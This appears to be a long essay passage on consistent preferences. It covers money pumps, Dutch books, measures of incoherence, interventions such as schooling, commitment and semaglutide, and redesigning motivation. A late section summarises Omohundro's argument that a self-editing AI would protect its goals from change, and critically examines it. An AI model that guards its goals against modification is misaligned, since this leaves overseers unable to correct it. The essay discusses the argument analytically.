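One answer is that the man never accepted that everything is worth the same. That conclusion follows from his preferences, just as any statement follows from two contradictory beliefs, but people with contradictory beliefs do not believe every statement. If he noticed that his valuations of an apple made $1 as good as $2, he would normally revise one of those valuations and keep his preference for more money.

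Each of the pizza eater's trades gave her a slice she liked better than the last, yet the whole series left her with her original slice and less money. Someone who enjoys swapping for its own sake could still be content, but most people would count the series as a waste. That gives her a reason to change, which depends on her preferring more money to less. An agent that held none of its preferences more firmly than the others would have no such reason.

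### Why groups get away with it

Hanson (2001), in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, points out that groups can be exploited in the same way as individuals. Suppose one flatmate has a concert ticket that she would sell for $1, and another would pay $3 for it. A dealer buys it for $1.50 and sells it to the second flatmate for $2.50. Together, the flatmates have the same ticket as before and a dollar less. A household that acted like one consistent person would not have lost the dollar.

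Few people would worry about this. Both flatmates are better off than before, and the dealer could not have made a profit if they had found it easy to trade with each other. Hanson notes that many towns work hard to attract low-cost businesses that "exploit" them in this way. If groups can live with such losses, perhaps individuals can too, since coordinating the parts of one brain may also be difficult.

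But the pizza eater's loss is more like that of a committee of three whose majority votes form a cycle than like the flatmates'. If the committee pays $1 each time it switches options, it will end up with the option it started with and $3 less, and every member will be worse off. Even if we think of the pizza eater as several agents with different tastes, each of them is worse off after a full cycle, because they have the original slice and less money to share.

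A second case, from the philosopher David Christensen, involves a real loss. A husband thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookmaker makes a separate bet with each, on terms that each considers fair:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker's bet with the husband | wins $3 | loses $1 |
| Bookmaker's bet with the wife | loses $2 | wins $2 |
| Bookmaker's total | wins $1 | wins $1 |

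The couple are sure to lose a dollar between them, yet their disagreement about the weather seems reasonable. Christensen concludes that a sure loss does not show that one person's beliefs at different times have to fit together either.

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, reply that such arguments apply whenever the parties share a goal and can coordinate their actions. A person's earlier and later selves usually meet both conditions, two strangers usually meet neither, and a couple who share a bank account and can talk before they bet fall in between. Easwaran and Stern are writing about beliefs, but the same conditions make sense for preferences too. They explain why one person has more reason than a crowd to avoid paying for nothing, and why that reason weakens if her earlier and later selves want very different things.

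Hanson suggests that people care so much about individual consistency because it shows off a good mind. Contradictions are easy to spot, and if weaker minds find them harder to avoid, avoiding them may impress potential mates. The essay does not test this explanation, but Hanson's more general point, that consistency is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the effort of maintaining it, does not depend on it. The Dutch participants who scored higher for consistency were also wealthier, though this doesn't show that greater consistency would have made the others richer.

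### Inconsistencies that come from a more complex mind

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that creatures with simpler minds can follow the axioms more easily. People notice more about the context of a choice, care about what it symbolises, and judge their own desires. This would explain why some animals do better than humans on tests of consistency, although the worms' odour cycle shows that not all animals do well.

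In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. People often refuse a small share because they find it unfair. In one experiment, chimpanzees playing a version of the game tended to take whatever they could get. In another, researchers disrupted activity in part of the prefrontal cortex of human players, who then accepted more unfair offers. This made them behave more like people who only want as much money as possible, but it was no improvement if they also cared about fairness.

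Stanovich illustrates conflicts about desires with a smoker called John, who prefers smoking to not smoking but would prefer to have the opposite preference. John may also have a third-order preference about which of these two preferences should win. An animal that has no views about its own desires cannot have this kind of conflict. John could end his by ceasing to mind that he smokes, but he would then lose the judgement that might help him to stop.

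The preferences in these examples violate fewer axioms than they seem to. John ranks smoking above not smoking and separately ranks his desires, so he can be in conflict with himself while his preferences between actions still form a consistent ranking. A player who refuses an unfair offer may also have consistent preferences over money and fairness. So Stanovich gives people a reason not to simplify what they care about in order to look consistent, but no reason to keep cyclic preferences once they have described their options fully.

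### Why nobody can check everything

Even someone who wants to be fully consistent could not make sure she was. In the 1980s, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered how long it would take to check a set of beliefs for contradictions by going through every combination of true and false. With 138 logically independent beliefs, there are 2^138 combinations, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 6 × 10^−24 seconds, would need more than 60 billion years, over four times the age of the universe, and people have far more than 138 beliefs.

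Going through every combination is the slowest method, and good software can often check thousands of statements quickly. But no known method is fast in every case, and a brain is much slower than Cherniak's computer.

Preferences are easier to check in one respect. To look for a cycle in a list of strict preferences, a person can cross out any option that no remaining option beats, and repeat. If at some point every remaining option loses to another remaining option, there is a cycle. With twenty options, she has at most 190 comparisons to check. But homes that differ in 30 yes-or-no features come in more than a billion combinations, which gives her over 10^17 pairs to compare.

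She can avoid most of this work by following a rule that is certain to be consistent, such as giving each feature a fixed number of points. Gustafsson compares complete preferences to a calculator, which can work out any sum when needed without storing every answer. But full consistency over a whole life is out of reach, because she would need a single rule that fitted everything she values and would have to apply it without mistakes.

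### Why it can help to get closer

An ideal that nobody can reach may still be useful. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compares consistency to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but a part that comes closer to one will usually work better.

Julia Staffel develops this idea for degrees of belief in *Unsettled Thoughts*. She identifies what makes the ideal valuable, finds a way to treat that value as a matter of degree, and then measures distance from the ideal so that getting closer brings more of the value. The two main values she considers are avoiding sure losses and having accurate beliefs.

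Konek gives a simple example in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. Joshua is 20% confident that a coin will land heads and 20% confident that it will land tails, though the two figures should add up to 100%. He considers 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and for one that pays $1 on tails, so he will sell both. He collects 40 cents and pays out $1 however the coin lands, so he is certain to lose 60 cents. The stakes total $2, which makes his loss 30 cents per dollar staked.

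If he raises both confidence levels by the same amount, his guaranteed loss falls and his beliefs become more accurate. The last column measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between his confidence levels and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't):

| Confidence in heads and in tails | Guaranteed loss per dollar staked | Inaccuracy, however the coin lands |
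|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 30 cents | 0.68 |
| 30% each | 20 cents | 0.58 |
| 40% each | 10 cents | 0.52 |
| 50% each | 0 | 0.50 |

He therefore gains something from each step, even if he never reaches 50%. One can measure his inconsistency either by the guaranteed loss or by the distance to the nearest consistent beliefs. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several measures of both kinds and recommends a corresponding pair, one of each kind.

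However, the guarantee applies only to moving directly towards the nearest consistent beliefs. Suppose Joshua gives heads 20% and tails 70%, then changes to 90% for heads and 10% for tails. He is now fully consistent, but if the coin lands tails, his inaccuracy rises from 0.13 to 1.62.

### Lower losses and worse choices

Konek also shows that a person can reduce his guaranteed loss and make worse decisions as a result. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time, and has a choice between two bets:

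| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet F | wins $3 | wins $4 | $3.80 |
| Bet G | loses $1 | wins $6 | $4.60 |

If he relies on his 20% confidence in heads, he correctly chooses G. Suppose he raises both confidence levels to 40%. His guaranteed loss falls by two-thirds, but F looks better than G once his confidence in heads exceeds one-third, so he switches to F and loses 80 cents on average.

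Joshua should have kept his confidence in heads at 20% and raised his confidence in tails to 80%. This would also have made him consistent, and it would have used what he knows about the coin. Konek keeps Staffel's general strategy but replaces guaranteed loss with a measure of how well beliefs guide choices. A superforecaster and a conspiracy theorist may both have consistent beliefs, and so avoid a guaranteed loss, but the superforecaster will usually make better decisions.

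### From beliefs to preferences

Part of Staffel's account also applies to preferences. Economists already measure inconsistency by the share of a budget that a person wastes, which was 20% for the fruit buyer. For a cycle, one could add up the most that a person would pay for each swap. If the ornament shopper would pay up to 4 cents, 2 cents and 1 cent for her three swaps, an exploiter can take up to 7 cents each time she completes the cycle. Halving the strength of all three preferences would reduce this to 3.5 cents, but he could still take up to 7 cents by leading her through the cycle twice. The measure therefore has to fix the number of trades.

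Accuracy is harder to apply to preferences. Joshua's beliefs can be closer to or further from how the coin lands, but there may be no fact about which ornament is best that would make one ranking more accurate than another. Without such a fact, a change in preferences can be an improvement only by the person's own standards, and those standards conflict when her preferences form a cycle. She can reduce her guaranteed loss to zero by becoming indifferent among all three boxes, but this helps her only if she did not really care which one she got.

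It can also be unclear how far a person is from the ideal. In an example from Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, a diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. When she sees that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than the Xi'an noodles, she orders the Xi'an noodles instead of the eggplant. Perhaps she has a fixed ranking but only a vague sense of it, and comparing the two noodle dishes gave her a hint about how much she likes one of them. Or perhaps she has no fixed ranking, and her preferences are just her tendencies to answer one way or another.

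Both models predict the same choices. In the first, her preferences are already consistent and she needs to know herself better, while in the second, they violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. She cannot learn from a record of her orders alone whether to work on her self-knowledge or her preferences.

### When correcting one error makes things worse

Two errors can cancel out. Suppose a task would burden a woman by 80 now and benefit her by 100 later, in units that measure how much she cares on reflection. She gives later benefits half the weight she thinks they deserve, but she also optimistically expects twice the benefit she will get. She therefore values the later benefit at 100 × 2 × ½ = 100, and rightly does the task.

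If she cures only one of these errors, her decisions can get worse. The table also shows a second task, which costs 150 now and brings 100 later, so she should refuse it:

| | Benefit as she sees it | Task costing 80 | Task costing 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 100 | does it | refuses |
| Optimism cured | 50 | **refuses** | refuses |
| Impatience cured | 200 | does it | **does it** |
| Both cured | 100 | does it | refuses |

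The entries in bold are mistakes. After a course in realistic forecasting, she predicts the future more accurately but ends up with worse results. After a course in patience, she spends time on things that are not worth doing. Economists call this the problem of the second best: if one condition for the best result is not met, meeting more of the others can make the result worse.

The errors do not have to cancel exactly. If she expected only 80% more than she would get, the benefit of the first task would look like 90, and she would still do it unless someone corrected her optimism. Impatience can protect people from other errors too. The pizza eater who gets bored after two swaps loses two cents, and she would lose more if she could concentrate long enough to keep swapping.

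A better way of deciding can also be less consistent than the one it replaces. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of someone choosing between cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car is consistent but foolish, because she would choose a car with a one-star safety rating over a four-star one to save a few dollars. She would choose better between similarly priced cars if she ignored price differences of less than $1,000 and took the safer car. But this rule can give her cyclic preferences, in which she prefers car A to B and B to C for safety, but C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper.

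The same paper argues that this often happens when people collect different methods for different problems. Someone with several methods is more likely to have one that suits the situation, but two of them may give different answers to the same question. Using one method for everything would remove the conflict but lead to worse decisions where that method works badly.

The car buyer could make good choices and still be consistent if she put a price on each star, as the woman choosing a flat did for sun and commuting time, and ranked the cars by price minus the value of their stars. But working out what a star is worth and doing the sums may be more trouble than an occasional cycle.

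### When partial progress helps

Partial progress is safest when the error being corrected has no useful effect. If someone takes a gamble that is worse than another in every way because the layout confused her, a clearer layout will help her whatever other mistakes she makes. Reducing random slips is usually safe too. But for the woman whose two errors cancel, a higher score for realism doesn't show whether she now chooses the right tasks, so she needs to look at how her decisions turn out.

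If several errors affect the same choice, it makes sense to consider them together. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Staffel's book, describes two ways to measure how close someone is to meeting several requirements of rationality. One measures the distance to the nearest state that meets all of them, and the other measures each requirement separately. With separate measures, the optimist's course in forecasting would count as pure progress. A joint measure would at least show that she does not yet meet all the requirements, although a shorter distance would not guarantee that her next decision would be better.

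She can still improve in stages if she corrects both errors together, so that they still cancel out. For example, she might first learn to expect only one and a half times the real benefit, and to give later benefits two-thirds of their proper weight instead of half. The first task then looks worth 100 × 1.5 × ⅔ = 100, so she still does it, and she still refuses the second.

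## What training, commitment and drugs change

The courses in patience and forecasting in that example are imaginary, but researchers have tested real ways of changing how people choose. Some reduce a person's mistakes, some hold her to a plan she will later want to abandon, and some change what she wants. A woman who learns to read price lists has the same preferences as before and follows them better. If she locks up her savings, she may still want to spend them. If she loses her taste for alcohol, one of her conflicting preferences is gone. Most trials measured savings, drinking or performance on a task, so one often has to infer what the results imply for consistency.

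### Schooling

The best evidence that education can make people more consistent comes from a trial in Malawian secondary schools, published by Kim, Choi and colleagues in 2018 and described in J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*. In 2012, the researchers picked classrooms at random and paid a year's tuition and fees for the girls in them, plus a small cash stipend. The support was worth about $70 per girl, and she had to stay in school to receive it. The main sample was 2,812 girls in the 9th and 10th grades. Four years later, the researchers asked the girls to divide money between safer and riskier payments, and between earlier and later ones, and scored their choices with revealed-preference tests.

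Girls who had received support in 9th grade scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group on the risk test and 3.1 points higher on the time test. J-PAL reports these gains as 4% and 3.7%, so the comparison group must have scored about 83 out of 100. The gain on the risk test is as large as the gap between people with high and low incomes in the Dutch panel, but it is only about a fifth of what the comparison group needed to reach a perfect score.

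Girls who had received support in 10th grade scored no higher than their comparison group. Because both grades received the money, this makes it less likely that the money itself caused the younger girls' gain. The support improved education only for the younger girls, who were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass the national exam at the end of 10th grade. It is less clear what they had learned that made them more consistent. Changes in their cognitive abilities, personality and economic preferences explained only about a third of the gain.

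An extra year of school had no such effect in England, which raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born after 1 September 1957. *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* compares 2,700 people born within three years of that date, who each made 25 choices about risk for real money. The reform affected people's qualifications and incomes, but not the quality of their decisions.

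Both results could be right. The English participants took the test decades after leaving school, when any benefit might have worn off, and an extra year may do less for a reluctant 15-year-old in England than for a girl in Malawi who would otherwise have dropped out. But the gain in Malawi appeared in only one of two grades, so some of it may be luck.

Neither programme was designed to teach consistency. The Cornell students' training was more direct, but most of their preference cycles returned within weeks. The effects of schooling may last longer if it improves general skills, such as calculating or paying attention to prices. Those skills would reduce errors, but they would not help someone whose values conflict.

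### Commitment

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs to be released. The ropes keep him to his plan, but he still wants to abandon it when he hears the Sirens.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a financial commitment device with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that restricted access to their own money. Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened one.

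A commitment of this kind could help the hyperbolic discounter keep to her plan of waiting for the $100. When the $60 becomes available, it is worth 60 to her, and the $100 due five days later is worth only 50. If she has signed a contract that charges her $15 for taking the smaller sum, taking it is worth only 45, so she waits. But she still prefers the $60 itself to the later $100, and would pay up to $10 to get out of the contract. Her behaviour matches her plan, although her earlier and later preferences conflict as much as before.

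If she had set the penalty at $5, the smaller sum would still have been worth $55 after the penalty, so she would have taken it and ended up with $5 less than she would have had without the contract. People who underestimate their future impatience can easily set the penalty too low.

*When Commitment Fails* reports on another savings account in the Philippines, which required regular instalments and let clients choose their own penalty for missing them. On average, the people offered this account saved much more at the bank. But average savings can rise even when some clients choose too small a penalty, miss their instalments and lose money.

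Wanting a commitment account is an unreliable sign of a self-control problem. Some of the 508 people who turned down the first account may have had no trouble saving, while others may have had trouble without realising it or needed to keep cash for emergencies. Those who accepted could also have had other reasons, such as keeping the money from relatives. Ashraf and colleagues therefore looked for self-control problems separately. Before offering the account, they asked clients hypothetical questions about waiting for money, which can show whether someone is more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones.

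### Stimulants

Some students and employees take prescription stimulants to work better. If people contradict themselves because they don't think hard enough, such drugs might make them more consistent.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested whether stimulants help people choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are a lamp that weighs 6 kg and is worth £12, and two clocks that each weigh 5 kg and are worth £9. The lamp has the highest value per kilogram, but anyone who packs it first can't add a clock without going over the limit. The two clocks together are worth £18. With more items, the best set becomes much harder to find.

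Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one in each session, without knowing which. In each session they tried eight problems twice.

The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also moved items in and out about six more times per problem than with the placebo, and about seven more times on dextroamphetamine. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance.

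The extra effort did not help. Participants solved about half the problems, with no clear difference between the drugs and the placebo. The total value they packed fell slightly on the drugs, and each move added less value on all three. The first full set they tried also shared fewer items with the best one, so they seemed to search less systematically. People who had gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the weaker performers tended to rise above it.

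A packing problem has a right answer, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone's preferences were consistent. If the drugs have the same effect on someone choosing between flats, that person will take longer to choose and contradict themselves more often. The participants were healthy and took single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, so regular users or people with attention disorders might respond differently.

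### Weakening a craving

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite. It also seems to reduce the desire for alcohol. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 adults weekly injections of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, though they drank on just as many days. They also drank less when offered their favourite drink in a laboratory, but only 25 people provided complete data for this comparison.

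The trial by Hendershot and colleagues shows that semaglutide can weaken the desire to drink. But they excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to drink less, so the participants may have had no objection to that desire, unlike the smoker John, who wishes he didn't want to smoke.

A larger trial included people who did want to change. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, recruited 108 people with obesity who were seeking treatment for their drinking. Half received semaglutide for 26 weeks, at a higher dose than in the earlier trial, and half received a placebo. Both groups could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The share of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 points with the placebo. After adjusting for how much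 participants drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) reports that doctors would have to treat 4.3 patients with semaglutide for one more to benefit, compared with at least seven for the medicines already approved.

Other trials have had mixed results. In a trial by Schacht and colleagues, reported by the medical news outlet AJMC (2026), oral semaglutide did not significantly reduce the main measure, craving set off by reminders of alcohol in the laboratory. It did reduce heavy drinking and other measures of craving. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* describes an earlier trial in which exenatide, a related drug, did not reduce heavy drinking among the participants as a whole.

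Weakening a craving can remove a conflict that commitment would leave in place. Suppose that in the morning a man gives a sober evening 10 points and an evening of drinking 6. By the evening, craving adds 6 points to drinking, so he prefers it by 12 to 10. If someone locks away the alcohol, he will stay sober but still want to drink. If a drug halves the craving, drinking is worth only 9 points, so he prefers to stay sober, as he did in the morning. If the drug reduces the craving by only a quarter, drinking is worth 10.5 points and he still drinks. Since craving varies from day to day, a modest reduction could keep him sober on some evenings and not on others.

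The change may last only as long as the treatment. According to AJMC, Klausen and colleagues did not collect data on drinking after their trial ended. Semaglutide also affects more than one desire. In Hendershot and colleagues' trial, people on the drug lost about 5% of their weight, and the few smokers among them cut down more than smokers on the placebo. Many people would welcome both effects, but someone who only wanted to drink less might also lose a pleasure in food that she wanted to keep.

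### Brain damage and brain stimulation

Brain injuries give some idea of what consistent choice depends on. Camille and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, gave a revealed-preference test to people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Activity in this region rises and falls with how much a person values an option. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports that people with damage there make inconsistent choices more often than people without it.

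These contradictions may come from unstable preferences rather than cyclic ones. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. When participants chose once between each pair of artworks, chocolate bars or gambles, the ventromedial group's choices formed 9.9% of the possible cycles, compared with 5.7% for the healthy group and 9.1% for the group with other frontal damage. The effect may therefore not be specific to the ventromedial region.

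Participants also made some of the choices 15 times, so Yu and colleagues could apply the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used on Tversky's gambles. For all three kinds of option, the choices of all 13 people with ventromedial damage were compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings. Five of the 60 tests on healthy people showed a clear violation. So the damage seems to make people's rankings less stable without making any one ranking intransitive. The review *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that the effects on consistency are small and that some studies do not find them.

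Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex can make some choices look more rational. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied 18 people with such damage, who learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on the outcome. The researchers found that their previous bet influenced the next one less than it did in healthy people.

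Another example is a form of dementia that damages the same region, among others. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* suggests that these patients may avoid the usual Allais answers because they do not anticipate regret. They also took more risks in another task. If so, the disease makes their choices fit the axiom by removing a feeling that gives other people a reason to violate it, and few people would accept that as a way to become consistent.

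One experiment has raised consistency by stimulating a healthy brain. Li, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making*, passed a weak electric current through the scalps of 102 people, above a region towards the back of the right side of the brain. A third of them received a current meant to increase activity there, a third received the opposite current, and a third received a sham treatment that stopped before they began to choose. Each then made 50 choices about dividing money between themselves and a food bank, at changing rates of exchange:

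| | Contradictions per person | Average consistency score | Share given to the food bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current meant to increase activity | 12.2 | 0.94 | 39% |
| Opposite current | 19.9 | 0.82 | 37% |
| Sham | 17.9 | 0.84 | 33% |

The improvement in the score is about three times as large as the one in Malawi, but the evidence for it is weaker. Each group had only 34 people, and Li and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. With a two-sided test, if the current had no effect, the chance of seeing such a large gap in contradictions between the first group and the sham group would be about 7%, above the usual 5% limit. For the gap in scores, the chance would be 1.5%, still below the limit.

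The current may also have changed what people wanted. The first group gave somewhat more than the sham group, though that difference could be due to chance. The first group gave 46% when giving was cheap and 30% when it was expensive, while the other groups barely responded to the price, so its higher scores don't seem to come from a habit of giving the same share every time. Li and colleagues think the current helped people judge the value of each option more precisely. They tested people only during the stimulation, which took about 12 minutes on average, so they don't know whether the effect lasts.

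Stimulating other areas has been less successful. In *Selective alteration of human value decisions with medial frontal tDCS*, a current over the ventromedial region made people's choices more random, and they chose the better option 8 percentage points less often. *Is value-based choice repetition susceptible to medial frontal transcranial direct current stimulation* reports that stimulation over the medial prefrontal cortex had no effect on people's tendency to repeat earlier choices.

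### How far present methods reach

Existing methods can probably reduce some errors, hold people to some of their plans and weaken some cravings. The schooling studies and the experiment by Li and colleagues measured consistency, but only in choices about money. Semaglutide had clear effects on behaviour, but the trials did not measure consistency.

A trial could test whether a drug resolves the conflict at little extra cost. Researchers could ask people in the morning and again in the evening how they rank drinking and staying sober that night, both before and during treatment. If the drug resolves the conflict, the two rankings should agree more often during treatment. If it only makes drinking less enjoyable at all hours, the rankings might shift without agreeing more often. Asking again after treatment ended would show whether the conflict came back.

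None of these methods has repaired a cycle like the ornament shopper's. More schooling might help her see the cycle, and a commitment could make her stick to one box, but she still wouldn't know which box to choose. A drug that made her care less about coloured glass would end the conflict only by removing her reason to want any of the boxes.

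## Redesigning human motivation

Semaglutide weakens a craving while someone takes it. A deeper redesign would change the brain that produces it, by altering a person's genes, implanting a device, or copying the brain into a computer and editing the copy. The human brain is far more complex than anything engineers have built, and doctors often fail even to repair it. So anyone who hopes to improve a healthy one needs a reason to think that's possible.

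### Why evolution hasn't made the change

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose testing an enhancement by asking why, if the change would be such an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer.

Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. This could apply to noise in people's valuations. If neurons could compare options more precisely by using more energy, selection would have favoured the extra precision only while it was worth the food, and food is now cheap. Cravings for sugar and fat are a clearer case, because they helped people survive lean times and now conflict with plans to stay healthy. Stimulants that reduce the need for sleep are more doubtful, because sleep does more than save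 energy.

People may also want something that selection does not favour. Suppose a woman wants her partner to have close friends but resents every evening he spends with them. Jealousy may have helped her ancestors keep their mates, but she doesn't judge her life by how many descendants she leaves. Weakening the jealousy would remove most of the conflict. Bostrom and Sandberg would still ask her to work out how the change would have reduced her ancestors' reproduction, and whether she can accept that effect. If she can't think of one, she should suspect that there is one she hasn't understood.

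Finally, selection may have been unable to reach the better design. People would be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so selection can't shrink it away step by step. Separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards may have survived for a similar reason, if a partly merged system would lead to worse choices than separate ones. An engineer could in principle make all the changes at once. Selection is also slow. A mutation that raises reproduction by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Money is only a few thousand years old, so selection has had little time to improve how people handle it.

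A change to human motivation does not pass the test just because it uses materials unavailable to evolution. Evolution could not have produced a silicon chip that remembers a person's choices and warns her before she completes a preference cycle. But neurons can store memories too, so one would still have to explain why people didn't evolve to remember their choices better. Perhaps preference cycles were too rare to matter.

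Passing the test removes one reason to expect a change to fail, but doesn't show that the change will work. Bostrom and Sandberg intend the test to supplement clinical trials.

### What engineers could alter

Genetic changes to make people more consistent are speculative. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest looking for ways to lengthen the period of brain growth, or adding helpful genes that have not yet spread far, but none of their genetic examples concerns consistent choice. A gene can also affect several traits at once. For example, one variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common.

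Brain implants already change what people want, though mostly by accident. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, who suddenly developed a strong taste for Johnny Cash's music. According to *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, a 64-year-old man attacked hospital staff and his family two days after surgery, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. The review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* reports that some people with Parkinson's disease became euphoric, gambled, or drove dangerously. Doctors can often reverse such effects by reducing the current or using a different contact on the electrode. Using an implant to change one chosen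 preference without affecting others is still speculative.

Editing a brain emulation is the most speculative proposal. An emulation would be a computer model detailed enough to think and act like a particular person, and nobody has made one of a human brain. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) thinks an emulation might inherit the person's motives, but warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. With a faithful copy and a good understanding of how it worked, an engineer could reduce the noise in its simulated neurons, reshape its discount curve, and restore a backup if the result was bad. The engineer could also reverse any one of the ornament shopper's three preferences, but would have to ask her which one to reverse.

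### Would a self-editing mind make itself consistent?

A mind that could edit itself might not need an engineer to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would remove its own inconsistencies. It would expect its later versions to modify themselves too, so it would have reason to state its present goals clearly for them. It would then look for weaknesses such as preference cycles. Competitors create pressure to fix only the weaknesses they have found, but a system that can inspect its own design could also fix the others, if that did not take too many resources.

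Once its goals were clear, the system would protect them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. The result is terrible by the agent's original standards, so it has reason to prevent any such change. There are a few exceptions, such as an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and lets others see it to deter attacks.

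The argument for protecting goals works well for an agent with a single goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they lead to, so it would probably keep the old one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind such arguments: the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, it can predict how an edit will change its behaviour, and its goals do not themselves favour the edit. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) adds that the formal proof assumes an agent that always chooses the best action and knows its environment perfectly.

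The ornament shopper fails the first assumption, because no utility function fits her preferences. Suppose she judges each possible edit by the box it would lead her to buy:

| Ranking she adopts | Box she buys | Edit she would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Box 1 | 3, 1, 2, because she prefers box 3 to box 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Box 3 | 2, 3, 1, because she prefers box 2 to box 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Box 2 | 1, 2, 3, because she prefers box 1 to box 2 |

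Her preferences between the edits form the same cycle as her preferences between the boxes. She may be glad to adopt any of the three rankings if it saves her from paying for endless swaps, but Omohundro's argument gives her no reason to pick one over the others. Once she has picked one, perhaps by tossing a coin, she will have reason to protect it as if she had always wanted it.

The argument works better for the hyperbolic discounter, who has a consistent ranking at any one moment. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show how such an agent could make its later choices follow its present ones. It would fix the weight of each future date on the day of the edit. In the notation used earlier for discounting, the value of a reward becomes

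V = A / (1 + k(D + m))

where m is the number of days since the edit. Suppose the woman with k = 0.2 makes this edit twenty days before she can have the $60. On the day, the $60 is worth 60 / 5 = 12 to her and the $100 due five days later is worth 100 / 6 = 16.7. These are the values they had when she made the edit, so she waits for the $100.

If she puts off the edit until the $60 is available, she locks in different weights. The $60 is then worth 60 to her and the $100 is worth 50, so she takes the $60. But if the same choice comes up again ten days later, the $60 is worth 20 under those weights and the $100 is worth 25, so she waits. Both her earlier and her later self have reason to become consistent, but the later self's edit favors the reward available that day.

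An agent that could make its preferences consistent might choose not to. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that it could restrict its future choices in other ways, as people do with commitment accounts. Full consistency may also take more effort than it is worth. Bostrom notes this about beliefs, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same point about preferences.

### Who approves the edit?

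A person with conflicting preferences has to decide which of them should judge a proposed edit. Suppose a lawyer is torn between her work and her children. She works late, feels guilty about it, and does neither job well. A clinic offers to weaken her ambition, to weaken her attachment to her children, or to weaken both slightly so that she can keep to a timetable. The scores are out of 10:

| | Success at work | Closeness to her children | Her approval of the edit a year later |
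|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4 | 4 | – |
| Less ambition | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Less attachment | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Slightly less of both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

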